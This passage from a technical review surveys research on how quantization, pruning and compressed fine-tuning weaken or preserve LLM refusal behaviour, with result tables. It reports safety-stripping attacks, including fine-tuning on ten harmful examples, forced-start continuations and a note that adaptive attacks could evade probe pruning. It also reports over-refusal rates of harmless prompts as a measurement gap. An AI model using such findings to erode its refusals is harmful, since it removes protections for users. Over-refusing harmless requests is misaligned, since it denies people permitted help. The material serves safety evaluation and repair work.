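That speed tempts some developers to quantize only the copy that writes the answers, since writing takes about 70% of RL training time. Gu and colleagues explain why this goes wrong. The training program has to correct for the difference between the two copies by weighting each token by

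w = probability under the copy being trained / probability under the copy that wrote it

When the copies agree, w is close to 1. Differences build up over a long answer, and unlikely tokens produce extreme ratios. A 0.03 difference in probability gives a ratio of 1.04 for 0.80/0.77 but 2.5 for 0.05/0.02. The garbled tokens are the unlikely ones, so a few bad answers can dominate an update. Gu and colleagues also rounded the copy being trained and discarded whole answers whose ratios were too extreme. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the average mathematics score was 45.7 with only the copy that writes the answers quantized, 51.2 with their method and 52.1 with 16-bit RL. Quantizing the 16-bit model for release might close the remaining gap.

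### When rounding during RL makes the model worse

Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite of the QATFactory result. They trained four Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with several combinations of RL and quantization. The "8-bit QARL" row shows RL with the attention layers' weights rounded to 8 bits. QLoRA freezes a 4-bit copy of the model and trains 16-bit LoRA adapters on it. The numbers are average rewards on five mathematics tests, where a correct answer earns 1 and correct formatting earns another 0.1.

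| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| 16-bit RL | 0.307 | 0.418 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| 16-bit RL, then 4-bit AWQ | 0.225 | 0.366 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| 8-bit QARL | 0.242 | 0.325 | 0.443 | 0.496 |
| RL with 4-bit QLoRA | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.554 | 0.556 |

Except at the smallest size, 8-bit QARL did worse than 4-bit PTQ, even though 8-bit rounding is much finer. The 4B model finished slightly below where it started. Rounding error in the final weights can't explain this, so the problem must have arisen during training. Kumar and colleagues suggest that quantized models generate worse answers to learn from, which resembles Cha and Cho's sampling trap. They also suggest that introducing rounding suddenly at the RL stage disrupts learning, and propose starting QAT before RL so that the model has already adapted. Meta's Llama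 3.2 pipeline similarly ran QAT before DPO.

The QLoRA row complicates their conclusion. QLoRA also trains on top of compressed weights, yet it beat 16-bit RL followed by 4-bit AWQ at three of the four sizes, so the failure was specific to one way of training a compressed model.

Quantization damage also differed between the two studies. AWQ lowered the reward of Kumar's 8B model by only 0.02, which left little for QARL to recover. Formats that also round activations do more damage. In Xu and colleagues' distillation tests, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 71.7% to 65.4% with the simplest NVFP4 rounding and to 44.3% with the simplest MXFP4 rounding. Training in compressed form is hardest to justify where PTQ already works well, so it is most attractive for formats like these.

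### Does training in compressed form weaken refusal?

All of these gains are in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the safety results look much worse. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) audited 66 quantized variants made with four PTQ methods and two training-based methods, QLoRA and plain QAT with the straight-through estimator. The two training-based methods were among the least safe. Le (2026) reports in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* that they sometimes did worse than deliberately uncensored models.

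In an earlier version of the audit, which covered only PTQ, a judge rated 93.1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,067 questions as safe. The figure was 89.5% after 4-bit AWQ and 63.3% for a copy with its refusal direction erased.

Le suggests two possible causes: the models forgot their safety training, or rounding damaged weights that refusal depends on. If the models forgot, it was probably because of the training data, and adding safety examples should help. If rounding did the damage, safety training might be less effective on the compressed model.

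Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, varied the data used to quantize Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization. They tested QLoRA and LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights. Each run used one of three sets of just ten examples. The first came from ordinary chat data, the second paired harmful instructions with harmful answers, and the third paired harmless-looking instructions with answers meant to make the model more compliant. The table shows attack success rates.

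| Method | Ordinary chat | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| LLM-QAT, 8-bit | 15.1% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 41.7% | 76.7% | 83.2% |

The paper's text gives 83.7%, not 71.2%, for 4-bit LLM-QAT on directly harmful data, but the pattern is the same with either figure. With ordinary chat data, going from 8 bits to 4 raised the rate by less than two points. Changing the training method raised it by about 25 points, and changing the data raised it by 35 to 66. If rounding were the main cause, 8-bit models should have been much safer than 4-bit ones. Gemma-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. On ordinary chat data, its rate rose from 9.2% to 20.7% with 4-bit LLM-QAT and to 39.4% with 4-bit QLoRA, and the 8-bit figures were only about two points lower.

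Chen and colleagues conclude that QAT generally preserves more safety than PTQ when the data is benign, which seems to contradict Kharinaev and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues tested AWQ, one of their two PTQ methods, under an attack that changes how the model samples its answers. Even the uncompressed Llama model had a rate of 29.8% under that attack, so AWQ's 42.4% can't be compared with the QAT figures. The other PTQ method, AQLM, involves some fine-tuning and had a rate of 18.5% on ordinary chat data, close to LLM-QAT's 16.9%.

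Fine-tuning can remove refusal even without quantization. Le cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Le fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate reached 89.4% for the full-precision model and 83.7% for a GPTQ-quantized one. SafeLoRA, a method that projects the adapters onto directions associated with safety, reduced both rates to 0.19%. The harmful examples overwhelmed any effect of precision, so this test can't rule out a smaller effect when the data is harmless.

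*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (2026) finds that quantized models lose substantially more safety during fine-tuning than full-precision ones. It attributes this to rounding errors, which first shift the model away from safe behaviour and then distort its training. Its method initializes the adapters with values that offset part of the rounding error and protect safety, then corrects the model again after training. This restored refusal and preserved performance on the intended task.

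The training data and objective therefore seem to explain most of the damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments, with rounding adding to it. Those experiments also used a different order from the one recommended here. They started with an aligned model and trained it on something else while compressing it, whereas OpenAI's pipeline does the safety training itself in the compressed stage. Chen and colleagues' repair method is closer to OpenAI's approach. It runs DPO on the quantized model, using safety examples built with the original model's help, and they report that it restored safety to the original's level with little loss of usefulness. A developer who uses QAT for accuracy should therefore include refusals and harmless borderline requests in the data, or run safety training afterwards on the rounded model.

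### The cost of committing to one format

Training in compressed form takes far more computing power than PTQ does. Xin and colleagues needed between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens for QAD, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues used eight H100 processors for most of their QAD runs and 32 for the 230-billion-parameter MiniMax M2.7. LoRA adapters cut memory use on Qwen3.5-9B by a factor of 2.9 but gave worse results than training all the weights. Developers can do this training for a few formats, but most volunteers can't.

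The benefit also applies only to the format the developer chose. If the developer releases the rounded weights but withholds the latent ones, anyone who wants another format has to round a second time. For example, moving from a grid with a step of 0.1 to one with a step of 0.07 turns a weight of 0.1 into 0.07 and a weight of 0.2 into 0.21. The W4AFP8 copy of Kimi K3 went through this kind of conversion. Publishing the latent weights would let others round only once, though the model would still have adapted to a different grid from theirs.

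## The case for protecting safety during compression

Developers can align the full-size model as usual and then change the compression method's criteria for what to keep, which takes less compute than training the model in compressed form.

Most methods aim for low reconstruction error, the difference between what the original computes and what the compressed copy computes. For one layer with weights W and input activations X, this is

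‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where Q stands for rounding and the expression adds up the squared differences in the layer's outputs. An error that turns a refusal into an answer counts the same as an equally large error that swaps one synonym for another.

Minimizing reconstruction error isn't wrong in itself, since a copy with no error would refuse exactly what the original refuses. It causes trouble when a format has too few bits to keep everything and the method has to choose which errors to accept. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that choice matters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits. The original model scored 62.6% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, and GPTQ cut this to 36.6%. OSTQuant, which reshapes the weights before rounding to keep the outputs close to the original's,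 reached 57.5%. Adding a loss designed for safety raised this to 60.1%. Better reconstruction recovered about four fifths of the drop, and the safety loss recovered half of the rest.

### Preserving what post-training added

The clearest evidence against minimising reconstruction error comes from Yu and colleagues, who propose delta-aware quantization (DAQ). In their example, a base model has a weight of 5.0, post-training raises it to 5.3, and the quantization grid allows only whole numbers. Rounding to 5.0 gives a squared error of 0.09 but erases the update. Rounding to 6.0 keeps the update's direction but gives a squared error of 0.49, so a method that minimises error rounds to 5.0.

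DAQ compares the updates before and after rounding. It tries 15 scales for each weight matrix and keeps the one that best preserves either the signs of the updates or their overall direction. This requires the base model's weights but no calibration data.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on dialogues written in a distinctive style, then rounded its weights to 8-bit floating-point numbers. They scored style and general ability from 0 to 2. "Distance" is how far the rounded weights are from the fine-tuned ones.

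| Version | Distance | Update signs preserved | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned model, 16-bit | 0 | 100% | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Simplest 8-bit rounding | 48,641 | 54.5% | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Scales with the lowest squared error | 28,634 | 52.3% | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| DAQ, preserving signs | 66,939 | 77.3% | 1.718 | 1.380 |

The scales with the lowest error brought the weights closest to the fine-tuned model's but removed nearly all of the new style. DAQ kept the style, even though its weights were further from the fine-tuned model's. General ability changed much less than style, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the loss.

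This experiment probably exaggerates the problem for other models. DeepSeek had released the base weights in 8-bit form, and Yu and colleagues converted them to 16 bits. The base weights were still on an 8-bit grid, like the 5.0 in the example, so rounding could easily undo small updates. Weights from a model released in 16 bits would be scattered between grid points, and some small updates would push them across a rounding boundary. The experiment also measured conversational style, so it's only indirect evidence about refusal.

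### Pushing the copy away from the pretrained model

Wee and colleagues' method builds on OSTQuant, which multiplies a layer's weights by a matrix T and its input by the inverse of T. The two cancel out, so the layer's output doesn't change until rounding, but a well-chosen T makes the rounding errors less harmful. Wee and colleagues choose T by minimising a contrastive alignment loss:

loss = KL(aligned ‖ copy) over S₁ − α × KL(pretrained ‖ copy) over S₂

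Each KL term compares two models' probabilities for the next token. S₁ contains the 500 tokens that the aligned model considers most likely, and S₂ contains the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and pretrained models. Within each set, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The first term pulls the copy towards the aligned model, and the second, weighted by α, pushes it away from the pretrained one. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

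Suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin only with "I", as in "I can't", or with "Sure". The pretrained model gives "I" a probability of 0.2, and the aligned model gives it 0.9. A copy that gives it 0.8 has a loss of −0.59, and a copy that matches the aligned model has a loss of −1.02. But a copy that gives it 0.99 has an even lower loss, −2.24. The loss therefore rewards a copy for refusing more readily than the aligned model.

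This contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that the full-vocabulary version of the loss, with α = 1, is lowest when the copy matches the aligned model exactly. In the example, that version also keeps falling as the probability of "I" approaches one. In practice, T can change only the rounding errors, which limits how far the copy can drift. Even so, at α = 1, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from about 8 to more than 69,000 in two variants that chose the second set of tokens differently. The published version stayed at 8.43.

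The method needs little data or compute. It uses the pretrained model and 128 passages from Wikipedia, with no safety data. It took 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B on one A100 processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

The gain of 2.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B is probably an overestimate, because Wee and colleagues compared values of α on SafetyBench itself. The other four values they tried gave gains of 0.6 to 1.5 points. The gain on Qwen2-7B was 0.3 points. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe option from a list, which isn't the same as refusing a harmful request. Wee and colleagues did measure compliance with harmful requests on Qwen2-7B, and their copy did better than those made with the other methods they compared.

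### Keeping some weights in 16 bits

Another approach is to find the weights that matter most for safety and leave them unrounded. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, score each weight by how sensitive the model's loss is to it:

safety score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions

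Sensitivity is the average squared gradient over 128 examples, and β is normally 1. Subtracting the second term lowers the score of weights that matter for everything the model does. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

Keeping 60% of the weights gives up most of the benefit of quantization. Leaving aside the shared scales, the weights average about 11 bits each, so the file is about 70% of the original size, compared with 25% for ordinary AWQ. Keeping 20% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowers the average to about 6.4 bits. At that setting, the rate of harmful answers on one test was still below the original model's (4.8% against 6.1%), but accuracy on SafetyBench fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

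Some of the results look too good. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests that a judge labelled safe.

| Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

In Korean and Arabic, the protected model overshot the original by more than 50 points, even though protecting weights should bring a model closer to the original. The protected weights were identical to the original's, so the shift must have come from rounding the other 40%. The protected model still did well on ordinary English instructions, but the researchers didn't test whether it had started refusing harmless requests in Korean or Arabic.

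Chen and colleagues tried something similar on Llama-2-7B-Chat, keeping safety-critical weights in 16 bits and rounding the rest to 4 bits. They measured attack success under six sampling settings. Compared with the original model at the same setting, ordinary 4-bit AWQ raised the rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points, while the protected version stayed within 1.3 points. This result is easier to believe because the protected model behaved like the original.

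### Repairing refusal

Chen and colleagues' main method, Q-resafe, repairs a model after quantization. The original and quantized models both answer each prompt, and DPO trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answer to its own. Nobody has to label the answers, but the quantized model also learns the original's mistakes, and it learns little about refusal from prompts that both models refused. Q-resafe scores each weight by the size of the weight times its gradient, updates the highest-scoring weights, and rounds each update to the model's format.

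By default, the repair updates 60% of the weights. On a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 42.2% before the repair. Updating all the weights lowered it to 1.6%, updating 60% lowered it to 1.8%, updating 40% to 5.5%, and updating 20% to 13.9%. Refusal therefore doesn't seem to depend on a small set of weights that developers can repair separately.

Most of the benefit comes from DPO. On a model quantized with LLM-QAT, SFT left the rate at 12.4%, while ordinary DPO brought it to 1.5% in 9.6 GPU-hours. Q-resafe, which updates only selected weights, reached 1.6% in 1.2 GPU-hours, so selecting weights saves time but doesn't make the model safer.

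*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to restore refusals that a model has lost through fine-tuning. In an aligned model, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different activations. Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning brings the two groups closer together, and their method pushes them apart again during quantization.

They first train a simple linear classifier for each layer of the aligned model, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Then they quantize the fine-tuned model, learning the scaling factors and the limits at which to clip large weights. For harmless prompts, the method minimises ordinary reconstruction error. For harmful ones, it minimises

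log(1 + e^(−s))

where s is the classifier's score for the rounded model's activations. This term shrinks as the activations move further to the harmful side of the boundary, where the aligned model would refuse.

The method handles one layer at a time, so a 7B model needs only 7 GB of memory and takes about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. In the main tests, Tan and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 8 bits. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers fell from 44.2% to 8.7%, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the harmful rate was 13.6% and accuracy was 45.4%. Rounding both to 4 bits gave a harmful rate of 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4% and the text became less coherent, so the low rate is weak evidence of safety.

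### Choosing what to prune for each prompt

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio et al., 2025) applies the same idea to pruning. It builds on probe pruning, which prunes while the model is running. Probe pruning passes a small sample of the input through a few layers, then uses the resulting activations to decide which channels (columns of a weight matrix) to leave out. The full weights stay in memory, so this saves computation but not storage.

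Alignment-aware probe pruning compares a sample's activations with stored activations from harmful and harmless prompts. If the sample's activations are closer to the harmful ones, the method keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total. It uses the ordinary importance score to choose which other channels to keep.

The abstract reports that this improves refusal rates by 50%, but the gain is relative, from 0.38 to 0.57 with 30% of channels pruned. The paper attributes both this result and a 37% gain to Llama-2-7B-Chat, so one of them probably belongs to Qwen2.5-14B. It also defines the unpruned models' accuracy at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones as 100%, which makes it hard to tell how much safety pruning removed.

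### How strong is the evidence?

The table shows one main result for each method. The three scores are for the original model, the model without the method, and the model with it. For Q-realign, the middle score is for the fine-tuned model.

| Method | Data needed | Models tested | Test | Scores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-aware quantization | None, but needs the base weights | DeepSeek-V3 | Conversational style, 0 to 2 | 1.71 → 1.08 → 1.72 | 15 scales per matrix |
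| Contrastive alignment loss | 128 Wikipedia passages and the pretrained model | Five models, 7B to 13B | SafetyBench accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% → 57.5% → 60.1% | 26 minutes on an A100 (7B) |
| Critical weight protection | 128 examples from each of several sets | Three models, 7B to 8B | Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% → 6.0% → 4.3% | About 11 bits per weight |
| Q-resafe | Prompts answered by both models | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | Attack success, Llama-2-7B | 0.3% → 42.2% → 1.8% | 1.2 GPU-hours |
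| Q-realign | 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, plus 1,000 for the classifiers | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | 0% → 44.2% → 8.7% | 40 minutes on an RTX 4090 |
| Alignment-aware probe pruning | Stored activations from harmful, harmless and general text | Three models, 7B to 14B | Refusal rate, 30% pruned | not given → 0.38 → 0.57 | Up to 30% of channels reserved |

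The methods can't be ranked by these scores because the tests and the initial safety damage differ too much. In the critical weight protection row, for example, AWQ hadn't made the model any less safe, so there was nothing to repair. Compute requirements are more informative. A volunteer with one good graphics card could run Q-realign, but not most training in compressed form.

The studies also varied in how closely their safety data resembled the test prompts. Patel and colleagues took both their stored activations and test prompts from WildJailbreak, though they didn't reuse individual prompts. When Chen and colleagues repaired models using harmful examples, both the examples and the test came from AdvBench. The Q-resafe result in the table is more convincing because the repair used ordinary chat prompts. Tan and colleagues also used different collections for calibration and testing.

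Over-refusal is a bigger gap. Only Patel and colleagues scored responses to harmful and harmless prompts together, and none of the other five papers reports a test of over-refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) describes a Qwen model that refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones before pruning. After the researchers removed some of its layers, retraining with safety data restored both rates. Repair without safety data left the model refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. If researchers tested only unsafe prompts, the first repair would look much better, and they would not see that the model refused about half of the harmless prompts. Q-resafe could have the same problem, since it trains the quantized model to copy the original's answers.

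Using only harmful prompts for calibration carries a similar risk. *Mask2Shield* (2026), a method for making refusal survive the removal of neurons, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones because training on harmful prompts alone could make a model refuse too often. When Tan and colleagues calibrated Q-realign on harmful prompts alone, the model gave very few harmful answers, but only because its text was incoherent. An even mix of harmful and harmless prompts raised the harmful rate from 8.7% to 15.8%. They settled on three harmful prompts for every harmless one.

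The attacks in these studies were mostly weak. Chen and colleagues varied the sampling settings, and Al Hakim and colleagues generated replies under 49 settings and kept the worst reply to each request. Neither group used adaptive attacks, which could be especially effective against alignment-aware probe pruning because an attacker who makes a harmful prompt look harmless to the method's check also switches off its protection.

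Al Hakim and colleagues partly replicated Q-resafe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reimplemented its way of scoring weights but didn't repeat the DPO training that produced most of its benefit. They used the scores to decide which 20% of weights to keep in 16 bits. Q-resafe's scores led to fewer harmful answers than the team's own scores on one test (3.4% against 4.8%) and more on another (9.3% against 6.7%). DAQ is the easiest of the six to try because its code is part of AngelSlim, Tencent's free compression toolkit, but Yu and colleagues describe their experiment as a pilot.

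## Does quantization weaken refusal?

Protecting refusal during compression is worthwhile only if ordinary quantization weakens it substantially, and audit results differ on how much it does. Post-training quantization to 8-bit weights rarely changes refusal much. At 4 bits, the results range from no change to a drop of more than 50 points.

Results were mixed from the start. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), an early audit of compressed models, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), showed that compression could either weaken or strengthen refusal, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness. Larger audits were also inconclusive. For example, Kharinaev and colleagues found no method that was consistently the safest across their 66 variants.

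### Builds that kept their quality and lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked whether good quality scores are enough to show that a quantized model is safe. The study covered 51 model-format pairs, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Eleven pairs were 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds, and the rest were GGUF files at up to seven levels of precision.

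Kadadekar looked for builds whose refusals fell by at least 10 points while text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline. Nine builds qualified, with refusals falling by 12 to 68 points, and seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds. Qwen2.5-1.5B's AWQ and GPTQ builds lost both quality and refusals, so a quality check would have caught them. The only other AWQ and GPTQ builds were the two of Qwen2.5-7B.

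The table shows the largest change in refusal for each format, as scored by a judge model. The digit in a GGUF name is roughly the number of bits.

| Format | Builds | Stable quality, fewer refusals | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
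| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M uses slightly more bits per weight than AWQ, but its largest change in refusal was about a twentieth of AWQ's. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after checking the other safety measures.

The AWQ and GPTQ figures are hard to interpret. The 68-point fall was probably measured by keyword matching, since the judge never recorded a change above 57 points. In Chimeraforge's *technical report 142*, which covers the same 51 builds, the keyword and judge refusal rates differ by more than 20 points for 23 builds. For Mistral-7B's GGUF files, the gap was 64 to 71 points. However, when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, none of the dangerous builds changed classification.

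The software may also have contributed to the fall in refusals. The GGUF files ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other programs, which might format chats differently. The two Llama-3.2-1B builds that lost the most refusals scored more than 8 points higher on text quality than the baseline. Quantization doesn't normally improve a model that much, so something else may have changed. Running a 16-bit copy in the same programs as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would show how much of the fall came from quantization.

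Kadadekar also proposed a warning sign, the Refusal Template Stability Index. In the damaged builds, refusals became longer and their stock opening phrases more varied. The index measures four changes from the baseline: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average refusal length. It scales each change to between 0 and 1 and adds them up, giving more weight to those that correlated most strongly with lost refusals.

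In Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and refusals got 68 tokens longer on average, giving an index score of 0.43. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index marked 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. These included none of the nine dangerous builds, nor a tenth build that narrowly missed the quality criterion. But Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same builds. The index also requires replies to harmful prompts, and a developer who already has those replies only needs a judge to measure refusal directly.

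### Small average changes and unstable answers

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, using six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six judge models scored about 322,000 replies. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

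Temperature had a larger effect on individual answers. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most likely next token, but at higher temperatures the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Prasad and Pal's measure of this instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1 for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little. The combined damage from quantization and high temperature was generally no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

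Larsen found a similar pattern in *The Instability of Safety* (2025). For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with inconsistent decisions rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Average compliance across four models was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the text was less coherent. Chen and colleagues also show a case where lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into an answer.

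Sampling alone accounts for most of the label changes between a model and its 4-bit copy. When Kaya sampled replies twice from the same 16-bit model, the labels differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The labels differed on 18.1% and 19.4% of prompts, respectively, between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions. An audit that counts label differences between one sampled reply from each version would greatly overstate the effect of quantization.

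Prosvirnin and colleagues used the popular bitsandbytes library to quantize six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters to 8 and 4 bits. The rate of harmful answers changed by less than 3 points in every case. They also identified the words each model's activations most strongly favoured just before it began to reply. They counted the words related to danger and refusal, and measured how often a random harmful prompt produced more of them than a random harmless one. For Qwen3-1.7B, this fell from 89.5% to about 85.4% at 4 bits. In all three ordinary Qwen3 models, words related to compliance became more associated with harmful prompts.

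They interpret these internal changes as an early warning of weaker safety. But Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8% at 4 bits, and they did not use an adaptive attack to test whether the model had become easier to jailbreak. Their list of compliance words also matches polite phrases that models use when refusing, so a change in refusal style could produce part of the effect.

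### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested fewer models but compared each build much more closely with its original. The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Every comparison used the same prompts at temperature 0, and Kaya decided on the main tests before collecting the data.

The forced start, described earlier, used 562 harmful requests, and the eight opening tokens came from a copy of the model with its refusal direction erased. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and wrote its own opening. The table shows the change in compliance rate, in percentage points, according to the judge. Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant.

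| Model | Forced start, 8-bit | Forced start, 4-bit | Free start, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya also hand-labelled every pair of replies that the judge had scored differently. In 34 pairs only the 4-bit build gave a harmful reply, and in nine only the original did. Based on the hand labels, the overall shift was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33, so its direction is much clearer than its size. The shift appeared with as few as two forced tokens. With none, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.3%, so a test of plain harmful requests would have shown a much smaller difference.

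Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, complied with fewer jailbreak prompts after quantization, 34.8% in 4 bits compared with 45.0% in 16 bits. But it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose, from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its refusals of XSTest's plain safe requests hardly changed. When Kaya made the replies to the jailbreak prompts begin with "Sure, here is", the drop in compliance disappeared.

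A smaller test would have led to a different conclusion about Qwen3-4B. On 200 prompts that Kaya used to develop the study, the model's 4-bit build complied 10 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The 8-bit builds show how much of this is ordinary variation. Between 65% and 93% of their forced-start replies were worded differently from the originals'. At 4 bits, labels changed on 8.0% to 18.5% of prompts, about twice as many as at 8 bits. Most of these changes cancelled out. For Llama-3.2-3B, 18.5% of labels changed in the forced start, but the overall rate did not change.

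### The pattern of the rounding error

Quantizing a model to 4 bits introduces a small rounding error in each weight. Refusal might be sensitive to any errors of that size, so that a given model would tend to shift the same way whatever the specific errors were. Or the shift might depend on which weights the rounding raises and which it lowers.

To find out, Kaya built 16-bit models with artificial errors. Kaya reversed the signs of the real rounding errors, and also tried shuffling the errors among the weights. In the four-weight example from the background section, the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.70 have rounding errors of −0.02, +0.01, −0.04 and 0, so reversing the signs gives weights of 0.14, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.70. Kaya also halved and doubled the real errors, and replaced them with random noise of the same overall size.

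The table shows the resulting compliance shifts, in points, for the setting where each model had shifted. The last four rows show other quantized builds of the same models.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three builds | −1.8, +0.9, +2.7 | −7.3, −6.0, −1.0 |
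| Random noise, three builds | −2.5, +1.1, +2.0 | +0.3, +0.8, +6.5 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The shifts grew almost in proportion to the real error and changed sign when Kaya reversed it. The shuffled and random errors moved the models by several points in either direction, but these shifts averaged close to zero. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

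This is well supported for Qwen2.5-3B and somewhat less so for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled builds all complied less often, by an average of 4.8 points, or nearly half the real shift. Llama may therefore tend to refuse somewhat more after any rounding-like error. Individually, neither reversed build differed significantly from its original, although each differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. Six shuffled or random builds per model also give only a rough estimate of a typical error's effect.

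The half-error version of Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, although its loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.005 per token, probably too little for a routine quality check to detect. MXFP4 increased this loss more than any other working format in all three models, but it didn't shift Qwen2.5-3B's results in the forced start. Kaya's results support Kadadekar's conclusion that general quality is a poor guide to refusal, even though the two disagree about which builds are damaged.

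### What the refusal direction predicts

If refusal depends on a direction in the activations, developers might be able to find a damaged build without reading its replies. One approach is to check whether the direction has changed. Kadadekar found that it barely changed in any AWQ or GPTQ build, including those that had lost half their refusals. Its cosine similarity to the 16-bit direction stayed above 0.97, where 1 means the directions are identical. A quantized model can keep nearly the same direction but use it differently.

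Kaya instead measured how far each prompt moved the activations along the original direction just before the model continued the reply. A lower value should mean less refusal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit build lowered the value by 0.80 and the reversed error raised it by 0.13. Refusal itself also fell with the 4-bit build and rose with the reversed error. As expected, halving the real error made the fall in the value smaller, and doubling it made the fall larger.

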